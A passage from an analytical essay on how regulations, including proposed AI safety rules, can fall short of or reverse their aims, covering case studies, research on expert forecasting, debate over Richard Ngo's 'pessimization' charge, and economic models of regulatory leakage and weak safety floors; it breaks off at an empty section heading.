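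The phrase "still growing" carries the real dispute. If demand for electricity stays the same, then:

extra fossil power and imports = nuclear power removed − extra renewable power that the phase-out caused

The closures would have done no harm to the climate or the air only if they had caused about one new unit of renewable power for every unit of nuclear power lost. They may have caused some, but Germany had subsidised renewables through guaranteed prices since 2000, and those subsidies would have kept attracting investment if the reactors had stayed open. The green-leaning Heinrich Böll Foundation's *German Coal Conundrum* conceded that the position of lignite, the dirtiest coal, was secure during the phase-out unless policy changed.

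Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, objected that everyone already knew coal was worse than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. The study does not address that question. The phase-out achieved the aim of ending accident risk at home, but it very probably worked against the aims of supporters who cared mainly about the climate or about deaths from energy production.

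### Woodpeckers in North Carolina

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids people to harm a listed animal or damage its habitat, even on their own land. Its supporters expected this to preserve more habitat. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old living pines, and a landowner whose trees attract the bird may lose the right to sell the timber. An owner can avoid this by cutting the pines before they are old enough for nests.

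In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) tested whether landowners destroyed habitat to avoid the Act's restrictions. They used records from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina to compare plots close to known woodpecker colonies with plots farther away. Owners near the birds were more likely to cut their trees and cut them at a younger age. Daowei Zhang (2004) used a survey of landowners and found that those who knew or believed a colony was within a mile were 25% more likely to harvest.

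The government had listed the woodpecker years before, and owners were acting ahead of the bird's arrival, though people often describe this as destruction ahead of a listing. A study of the pygmy owl in Arizona by John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood (2006) is closer to that description. Developers there built about a year earlier on land that the government was proposing to designate as critical habitat.

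Woodpeckers settle in mature pines, which are also the most valuable to sell, so some of the difference between plots may have nothing to do with the law. The studies adjust for the timber on each plot, and the owl study found a similar pattern, so the incentive was probably real. But the studies do not show that the species would have been better off without the Act. Much of the woodpecker's habitat is on public land, where there are no private owners to pre-empt the Act. From 1995 officials also offered "safe harbor" agreements, which promised landowners no new restrictions if their good management attracted more birds. In 2024 the government moved the woodpecker from endangered to threatened, a less serious category.

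Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina (2007) tried to estimate the net effect of listing by comparing listed species with similar unlisted ones. On average, listing appeared to harm a species when little money followed and to help it when the government spent heavily on recovery. A matched comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one suggests that the same legal rule can achieve its aim or work against it, depending on its budget.

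### Criminal records and job applications

Many American employers used to ask applicants to tick a box if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about records. Campaigners wanted more people with records to find work, and because black men are more likely to have records, they also hoped to narrow the racial gap in hiring.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and criminal records to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. At companies that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see a record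 probably guessed from race, a form of statistical discrimination that hurt black applicants without records and helped white applicants who had them.

Because callbacks don't always lead to jobs, Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) studied employment in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*. They used a monthly government survey and differences in when places adopted the laws to estimate that employment among young black men without college degrees fell by 3.4 percentage points.

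Later studies have weakened that finding. Anne Burton and David Wasser (2024) corrected errors in how the original study had coded the laws and reran it. The monthly survey still showed a similar result, but a much larger annual survey no longer showed a clear effect, although its size should have made one easier to detect. Evan Rose (2021) followed people with records in Seattle and found that the city's law had a negligible effect on their employment, perhaps because employers checked for records later.

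The callback experiment is the strongest evidence of a reversal in any of these cases, because it randomly varied whether applicants appeared black or white. But it covers only the campaigners' secondary goal, in two places and at one stage of hiring. The Seattle evidence points to no effect on their main goal.

### Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gave people more control over their personal data and exposed companies to large fines. The European Commission also expected businesses to save €2.3 billion a year by following one law instead of many national ones.

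*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. A week after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Every vendor that handles visitors' data adds to a website's legal risk, so websites have a reason to drop the obscure ones.

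In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones. Most apps that disappear have few users, so losing them may have mattered little. The apps that developers never built matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular. The estimated loss to consumers, also about a third, relies on a model of which apps would have appeared without the law. The law applied to any app offered in Europe, so the researchers had no clean comparison group.

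Neither finding shows that the law reduced privacy. A privacy campaigner would welcome the initial fall in the number of vendors receiving data. By the end of 2018, total vendor use and concentration had both returned to about their earlier levels, although the effect persisted among advertising vendors. The GDPR is better evidence that regulation can reduce competition than that it can work against its supporters' aims. Critics of AI rules who cite it are usually making a claim about competition, and an advocate who accepts fewer AI developers in exchange for safety could agree with them and still support the rules.

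### Replies to Tabarrok

Mjreard, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, accepted that whole fields of regulation can turn out badly on balance but argued that this tells us little about the best efforts within them. Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s helped the climate enormously, and the people who pushed for it did not have to support closing nuclear plants. Others will write AI laws whether or not safety advocates take part, so if advocates stay out, those laws will lack their proposals. Tabarrok called the argument fair but answered that even narrow campaigns spread a fear of AI that others can use to promote bad policies.

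Mjreard's example works well for measures that stand alone. A solar research grant doesn't give officials the power to hold up other people's projects. NEPA created a general procedure that every later administration and litigant could use. A law requiring government approval of AI models would be closer to NEPA than to the grant.

Another commenter, tlevin, pointed out that Tabarrok had argued that governments will regulate AI badly by default, which is a weaker claim than that advocating specific rules does harm. To support the stronger claim, Tabarrok would have to justify the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict the next one, by showing that laws like NEPA either resemble AI policy more closely than the successes do or outnumber them. The successes tlevin had in mind included the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

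Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong that advocates know regulation often misfires and support it because they expect worse without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise, and favoured specific duties, such as making companies publish what their internal systems can do, over more regulation in general. Richard Ngo disagreed, arguing that someone who thinks the situation is hopeless should be especially careful not to make it worse, because the cases where we survive may be those where that person was mistaken. Ngo had also seen very little writing by advocates on how regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, might raise the risk of catastrophe. The surgery comparison depends on evidence that the operation helps similar patients, so the argument still depends on which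 past regulations are comparable.

### Why a list of reversals can't give a rate

The ban-the-box and woodpecker cases became standard examples because their results surprised people. A study showing that a law did roughly what its supporters intended is less likely to become famous, or to be written at all.

Suppose that a country passes 1,000 rules and 20 of them are reversals, a rate of 2%. Researchers publish well-known studies of half the reversals but only 1% of the other rules:

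well-known reversals = 20 × 0.5 = 10

other well-known rules = 980 × 0.01 ≈ 10

Half of the famous cases are then reversals, 25 times the true rate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Collecting more examples in the same way would not fix the problem. To estimate the rate fairly, researchers have to choose a group of rules before anyone knows the results, such as every state's voter ID law, and count all the outcomes. The election studies come closer to doing this.

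A list of reversals is still useful for showing how a rule can fail. The woodpecker studies are a reason for anyone drafting an AI law to ask what companies could do in the months before it takes effect, whether or not such behaviour is common.

### Rules that met or beat expectations

Lists of successes have the same bias, so they can't show how often regulations backfire either. They do show that a powerful rule doesn't inevitably work against its supporters' aims.

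The United States began limiting lead in petrol in the 1970s. Joseph Annest and colleagues (1983) tested the blood of a national sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980 and found that the average lead level fell by about 37%, closely following the decline in leaded fuel. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated the atmosphere without these controls and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065. Countries first agreed only to halve CFC production, but later phased it out almost entirely. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and governments had to restrict those in 2016.

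Regulations can also turn out better than forecast. In 1990 Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide permits to reduce acid rain from power stations. Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins (2013) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that emissions fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004 while power from coal grew by 25%, at a much lower cost than forecast. Part of the saving was luck, since railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the West cheap to transport. Most of the benefit came from an effect the designers had not emphasised. Cutting sulphur reduced fine particles in the air, and the lives this saved were worth far more than the protected lakes and forests.

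In all three programmes, officials regulated a measurable substance that a limited number of companies produced or emitted, and those companies had a substitute or soon found one. Advanced AI is also developed by a small number of companies, but there is no agreed measure of its danger, and developers have no obvious substitute for a more capable model. These successes are therefore imperfect precedents for AI, as is NEPA, which imposes duties on every federal agency.

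Steam boilers may be a closer precedent, because they were a new and profitable machine that few officials understood. Congress passed a law in 1838 after a series of fatal steamboat explosions, but it left local judges to appoint inspectors and never defined a safe boiler. Boats continued to explode. A stricter law in 1852 required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and made the industry safer, though enforcement stayed patchy. In 1865 the overloaded *Sultana*, running on a badly repaired boiler, blew up and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress finally set up a central inspection service with uniform standards in 1871, and never again needed to overhaul the system so thoroughly. The rules took 33 years to get right, and legislators learned what to fix from disasters that were terrible but local. Advocates who expect a weak AI law to improve in the same way are assuming that its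 early failures will be visible and that society will survive them.

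## Deciding how far to trust expert and advocate forecasts

Psychologists and economists have measured how well people predict by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the results and then scoring all of them, which avoids the bias in lists of famous regulations. The best-known of these studies aren't about AI, and few concern laws, but they give some idea of how much informed people can foresee.

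### How well experts predict

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades on the best-known study of expert forecasts, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts answered roughly 27,000 questions. On average they did about as well as someone who gave each outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain never happened.

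Tetlock also recorded how the experts explained their failed forecasts. Many said that they had almost been right, that only the timing was off, or that theirs was the better mistake to make. Someone whose forecast about a law has failed can make all of these excuses and also claim that things would have been even worse without the law.

Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023) ran a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists forecast a year of monthly changes in American society, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. A second round six months later had 120 teams. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guess of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the particular subject, relied on past data and kept their models simple.

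Both projects scored predictions of what would happen. It is harder to score predictions of a policy's effects, except in randomised experiments, where a control group shows what would have happened without the policy.

Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2021) ran a "megastudy", an unusually large experiment, with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists working in small teams designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise. Presumably each team expected its own idea to work, but only 45% of the programmes clearly raised gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. Outside judges could not predict which would do best. A second megastudy, published in 2022, tested 22 text messages about flu vaccination on nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers. The most effective message told people that a flu shot was waiting for them, and neither experts nor laypeople had predicted that it would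 do best.

Nudges used by governments can have much smaller effects than those reported in academic journals. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) gathered 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two large American nudge units, teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders. The average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Most of the gap arises because journals tend to publish striking results. Most people asked to predict the nudge units' results guessed too high, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right on average.

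The practitioners probably did well because they run many trials and see each result within weeks. Expert groups can also do well in a simple setting. DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academics how 15 incentives would affect effort on a dull keyboard task, and the average of their forecasts beat 96% of the individual ones.

People who campaign for AI laws get hardly any practice at forecasting what a law will do and then checking the result. Few AI laws exist, their effects take years to appear, and there is rarely a control group. Political parties have far better feedback, and they still misjudge which voting rules help them.

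Good evidence also helps less if people read it selectively. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) showed results from impact evaluations to policymakers, practitioners and researchers at development-bank workshops and measured how their beliefs changed. The policymakers changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. An official who reads ten mixed studies of a favourite programme this way could end up more confident than the studies justify.

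### A good record on AI progress

AI forecasts have been scored, but mostly those about how fast the technology improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd reckons that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

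| Measure | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
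| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's. The biggest miss seems to have come from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

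Other forecasters did better than Todd. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for that year, against a result of 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on a hacking test. Like Todd, they underestimated progress on these tests, but by much less. On a question closer to policy, Todd and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

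None of this tells us who can predict the effect of a law. Someone who foresaw the FrontierMath score knew something about training methods and trends. To predict what a testing law will do, that person would also need to know how companies will comply and how strictly officials will enforce the rules. Suppose a forecaster has an 80% chance of being right about each of these three things, and the chances are independent:

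0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A forecaster who is good at every part of the problem would then get all of it right only about half the time. Company leaders did well in Todd's scoring, but they also lobby over AI laws. Their record mostly reflects knowledge of what their own laboratories were building, which gives them no special insight into how a ministry will use a licensing power in ten years.

Other people in the field publish and check their own predictions. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo revisits a 2021 essay in which he tried to describe the world five years ahead. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is part of a yearly series whose editors grade their forecasts a year later. Its policy forecast for 2027 is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases made by AI agents.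 That forecast will be easy to grade, but if it is correct, it will show only that the forecaster can tell which rules are coming. An AI safety advocate deciding whether to back a bill has to predict its effects, which in this case would mean judging whether the rule will reduce fraud or lead shops to refuse purchases by agents.

Anyone who wants their forecasts of policy effects to be trusted should be able to show a dated list of their past forecasts of this kind, including those that failed. If an advocate or critic has no such list, it is fair to assume they predict policy effects about as well as an ordinary person, even if they have predicted AI benchmark results well.

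### When the experts all agree

Legislators often hear that experts agree on a measure. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. The survey listed 50 practices that might be expected of companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks). Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed with each of five practices: assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders audit models, restricting how customers use them, and "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

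Near-unanimity among people from rival companies and their critics suggests that a law requiring these measures would meet little principled resistance from specialists, at least given their views in 2023. But the survey asked what companies should do, so a respondent could strongly agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities while expecting the tests to miss most dangers.

Agreement on a forecast would be better evidence, provided the experts had reached their views separately. If 51 people each had a 60% chance of being right and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 93% of the time, but the group would typically split about 31 to 20. A split of 50 to one means either that the question is easy or that the respondents have learned from the same papers, colleagues and arguments. In the second case, agreement among 50 experts may be little better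 evidence than agreement among a few. AI governance is a small field, and whoever invites the respondents also decides who counts as an expert in it.

People can also agree on what to do next while disagreeing enormously about the problem they are trying to solve. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026, for example, favoured more advocacy and policy work despite this kind of disagreement.

### Ngo's charge of "pessimization"

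Advocates also have a track record in research, since many people who worry about AI spent the past decade on work they expected to make it safer. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI during those years, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the plan went badly wrong. The alignment community set out to advance alignment faster than "capabilities", or what AI systems can do, but Ngo thinks it mainly sped up capabilities. He calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

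Much of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI developed it for language models as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. It also made the models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of one more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT combined this method with code from WebGPT. Several safety-minded researchers had joined the WebGPT project partly because they thought a model that can look things up might be more honest. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

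Ngo describes a similar pattern at two rival companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind and began its first large language model, then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper proposed to study alignment by building a general-purpose assistant, a forerunner of Claude. The researchers had to invent such assistants before they could try to make them safe.

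People justified some of this work with forecasts about timing. According to the "overhang" argument, going faster today is safer because if developers hold back, computing power and untried ideas will pile up and later cause a sudden, more dangerous rush of progress. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told staff that quicker progress would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo stopped believing Altman was sincere after learning of the plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that computing power.

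Ngo calls a related habit "jumping down the slippery slope". People decide that a bad outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up among its main causes. Ngo's example is the email in which Altman proposed OpenAI to Elon Musk. Altman reasoned that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be better for someone other than Google to develop it first. An advocate can reason the same way and help draft a bad law because some law is coming. Ngo thinks most attempts to govern AI are even more likely to backfire than research is, because politics is so adversarial.

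Ngo argues that a community should not be trusted with more power just because it has good intentions, if its efforts keep having the opposite of their intended effect and it doesn't hold its leaders accountable for that. He does not claim to know that faster progress has harmed the world.

Much of the argument that followed was about counterfactuals. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed that people following a policy that made things worse should abandon it, but wanted a fuller account of what the research had achieved. Marks wrote that current models could have been far more destructive, or could have lacked the readable chains of reasoning that let people monitor them. Ngo answered that such an account would require counterfactuals nobody can evaluate reliably, and attributed most of the good news to luck.

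Another commenter pointed out that "pessimization" naturally means doing worse than if the community had done nothing, whereas Ngo's supporters were comparing the community's record with that of a community that had worked only on safety. One supporter accepted that alignment was probably no worse, at any given level of capability, than if the community had never existed. That supporter still thought it plausibly worse than if safety researchers had stayed out of capabilities work. In the terms used for policies, the community's record would be a shortfall at worst under the first comparison, and it looks like a reversal only under the second.

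Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Another participant in the discussion accepted that people often rationalise, but saw no good alternative to weighing likely consequences as honestly as possible. Ngo replied that people in the field have a responsibility to find one and should otherwise leave, because doing nothing is better than contributing to a field that can't steer its effects. The participant thought the field's good work outweighed the harm, so leaving would be a net loss.

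A commenter showed Ngo evidence that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a severe critic of most alignment research, had praised one of the early papers on training with human feedback. Ngo called this surprising and said it made the work look somewhat more like a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

The cases also have the same selection problem as lists of famous regulations. Jan Kulveit recalled that in early 2023 his research group in Prague discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable and chose to publish none of them. Nobody gets credit for that sort of restraint, and it doesn't appear in a history of breakthroughs, so we can't calculate a failure rate from Ngo's account. The account does show that very able people with inside knowledge and a sincere interest in the outcome can be wrong about the direction of an effect, as well as its size.

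Ngo proposes treating appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the speaker has shown unusual integrity. In policy, this would rule out too many arguments, because no one can judge a law without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Ngo also suggests, more usefully, that people say in advance which beliefs a decision depends on and publicly admit it if those beliefs prove false. Advocates can state such beliefs as forecasts with a date and a number.

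### Discounting a forecast

A forecast that may have the wrong sign is worth less than its headline figure, and simple arithmetic shows how much less. Suppose that forecasts of a policy's direction are right 70% of the time, and that when they are wrong the policy does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good:

expected benefit = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, or 40% of the headline figure

Supporters of the invented law on renting computing power forecast that it would leave 30 fewer groups able to train a dangerous model. With this discount, they should expect 12 fewer.

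Losses need not be the same size as gains. Let *p* be the chance that the forecast has the direction right, and *k* the size of the loss compared with the size of the gain:

expected share of the headline figure = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

If a failed version of the law would attract twice as many groups as a successful one would deter, *k* is 2, and the expected benefit falls to 0.7 − 0.6, or 10%, which is three fewer groups. If it would attract three times as many, the result is −20%, so supporters should expect six more groups than if they had done nothing, even though they are probably right about the direction of the law's effect.

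| Chance that the direction is right | Loss equal to gain | Loss twice the gain | Loss three times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | −20% | −60% |
| 70% | 40% | 10% | −20% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The 70% is only an illustration. No study described here measures how often AI policy forecasts get the direction right, so it makes sense to try several rows and see whether the conclusion still holds.

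The formula also leaves out the most common result in the election studies, which is no measurable effect. Suppose a rule has a 50% chance of helping, a 35% chance of doing nothing and a 15% chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit is then 0.50 − 0.15, or 35% of the headline figure. The headline figure may also be too large. Nudges at scale had about a sixth of the effect that journals reported, and a similar reduction would cut 35% to about 6%.

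Critics' forecasts that a rule will do harm need the same discount. If a supporter and a critic always predict opposite directions for the same rules, and the supporter is right 70% of the time, the critic is right at most 30% of the time. Without a scored record for either of them, nobody can tell which is more accurate.

Improving a forecast is difficult, but the people who draft a law have some control over how much harm it does if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a law would do twice as much harm if the forecast is wrong as it would do good if the forecast is right. Raising the forecast's accuracy from 70% to 80% would then raise the law's expected net benefit from 10% to 40% of the benefit it would bring if the forecast is right. Halving the harm while accuracy stays at 70% would have the same effect. A clause that makes the law expire unless legislators renew it might achieve that, provided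 the harm stops when the law does.

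## Working out how companies and governments will respond

Companies' responses to a law can change the size of its effect or even reverse it, but forecasters often assume that everyone the law covers will obey and otherwise carry on as before. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), a critique of risk-based AI rules, lists other ways companies may respond: they can reduce their formal exposure to a rule without reducing the harm, shift work to another organisation or country, push risk onto their customers, or switch to practices that officials watch less closely. The paper describes these as ordinary reactions to competition and limited resources, so forecasters can predict them without assuming bad faith, and can estimate some of them before the law passes.

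### Activity that moves out of reach

A rule makes some work slower or more expensive for the developers it covers. Customers, investors and staff notice, and some of the work moves to developers in other countries or to ones too small for the rule to cover. The damage depends on how much work moves and how risky it is once it has moved.

In an invented example, covered developers produce 80 of the world's 100 units of AI risk, and a rule cuts theirs by 10%:

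risk if nothing moves = 72 + 20 = 92

Now let a share *x* of the covered developers' activity move to uncovered developers, where it is twice as risky as it was before the rule:

total risk = 72 × (1 − *x*) + 160*x* + 20 = 92 + 88*x*

The rule saved eight units, so the gain is gone once 88*x* reaches 8, which happens when about 9% of the activity has moved. If *c* is the cut in risk and *m* is how many times riskier the activity becomes when it moves, the general formula is:

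break-even share = *c* ÷ (*m* − 1 + *c*)

| Cut in covered developers' risk | 1.25 times as risky elsewhere | Twice as risky | Three times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 25% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 20% |

The break-even point doesn't depend on the 80 units. It would be the same for a rule that covers only 30, though the possible gain or loss would be smaller. If uncovered developers are no riskier than covered ones, the gain disappears only when all the activity moves. Stricter rules can remain beneficial despite more leakage, but they also give developers more reason to leave, so a bigger cut doesn't necessarily make a rule safer.

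Only moves that the rule causes belong in *x*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model a few weeks after the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, but Moonshot had presumably been developing K3 for much longer. Customers who switched to K3 because they had lost access would be better evidence of substitution. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but some of that spread would have happened without controls.

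Activity can start moving to developers that a law doesn't cover after the law passes but before it takes effect. If those developers' sales, hiring and orders for computing power start growing faster in that period than before, and faster than in similar markets that the law doesn't affect, the shift has probably begun.

### Products just under the line

When a regulation applies only above a fixed threshold, a developer whose product would land slightly above it can save money by scaling the product down or describing it differently. Nvidia scaled down chips to sell them to China under American export limits. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicts that AI companies will describe a new, more dangerous model as a slight improvement on an old one to avoid the cost of recertification.

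The post cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent. Boeing presented the aircraft as a version of an existing one, which spared airlines much of the cost of retraining pilots, and added software that made it handle like its predecessors. That software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The case shows that a company can miss or hide a new danger when it has a strong reason to call a product old. AI companies could do the same if a law treated updates much more lightly than new models.

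Economists detect companies avoiding a regulatory threshold by looking for bunching, where many products fall just below the threshold and few or none fall just above it. Only a few frontier models appear each year, so bunching would be hard to see. A better sign would be a developer telling officials that an update is minor when the model's test scores have risen as much as they did between earlier generations. Bunching can also be harmless, because a company that stays below the threshold by building a less dangerous model has done what the rule's supporters wanted.

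### A safety floor that lets someone else do less

Many AI products pass through at least two companies, so regulating one can change what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use such as summarising doctors' notes.

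The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a safety floor for one company, both or neither.
2. The companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist pays to bring the model up to a safety level *g*.
4. The specialist pays to raise it to a final level *s*.
5. They sell the product and divide the money.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals *s*. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which means every further improvement costs more than the last. If the generalist's share of revenue is *d*:

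generalist's profit = *d* × *s* − *g*²

specialist's profit = (1 − *d*) × *s* − (*s* − *g*)²

If the two companies split revenue equally and there is no regulation, each receives half of the extra revenue from any safety it adds, and stops when the next improvement would cost more than its share. Each therefore adds 0.25, bringing the product's safety to 0.5, and earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The generalist moves first and knows that the specialist must meet this floor or give up the product. If the generalist adds nothing, the specialist has to pay about 0.240 for the whole improvement and receives 0.245 in revenue, so it still goes ahead for a tiny profit. The generalist also collects 0.245 without spending anything, and final safety falls to 0.49.

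A somewhat lower floor reduces safety more. If the generalist adds no safety, it earns half the floor, which is more than its usual 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. Floors below 0.375 therefore change nothing, but a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers the product's safety to the floor itself, a loss of almost a quarter at worst.

| Rule, with revenue split equally | Safety added by generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
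|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.38 on specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Floor of 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Floor of 1 on specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 on generalist and 1 on specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the specialist alone does raise safety in this example. The specialist could not afford to reach the required level of 1 on its own, so the generalist adds just enough to keep it in business and takes all the profit. With floors on both companies, each can rely on the other to do its part, so safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Their combined profit is highest when each adds 0.5, but neither will do so voluntarily, because it would bear the full cost of its own work and receive only half the revenue.

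Bargaining over the split doesn't solve the problem. If the companies know that the floor is 0.49 and choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the generalist's share rises to about 88%. The generalist then adds 0.245, nearly as much as before, but final safety is still 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a richer game, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found floors that backfired under each of three standard ways of bargaining. In the revised version of their paper, they prove that some weak floor on the specialist will backfire whenever costs are quadratic, both companies get some revenue, and the market already leads them to invest in both safety and performance.

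That last condition matters for AI safety advocates. If customers pay nothing for a kind of safety, companies add none without a law, so a regulatory floor can't reduce it. A clinic will pay for software that makes fewer medical errors. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers. The finding is more worrying for rules on everyday product errors than for rules on catastrophic risk.

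The game also assumes that the specialist can do whatever safety work the generalist leaves undone. Laufer casts doubt on this in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, because a company adapting a model cannot easily find flaws it inherited. The generalist can't skimp on safety without losing the sale if the official test catches those flaws, but if it misses them, the product can pass and still be more dangerous than the game predicts.

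The backfire disappears under different assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider selling to several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. A floor below what those firms already do has no effect, and a higher one increases investment, although a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using the model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simpler costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events may also matter, because Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so a provider that skimps has a less valuable model to sell. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, and both models assume that the regulator can enforce the floor.

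When a version of the first paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, Yildirim (2026) covered it for Gizmodo under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is broader than the finding, which concerns weak floors that fall mainly on specialists. Laufer wrote that the model is "not a measure of any existing law".

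A minimum safety standard at or above the level companies would reach anyway cannot backfire in this game, which suggests that officials should find out what companies already do before setting one. If a rule for specialists is having the predicted effect, general-purpose developers will cut their own testing or rewrite contracts to make customers responsible for testing.

### Amendments before the vote

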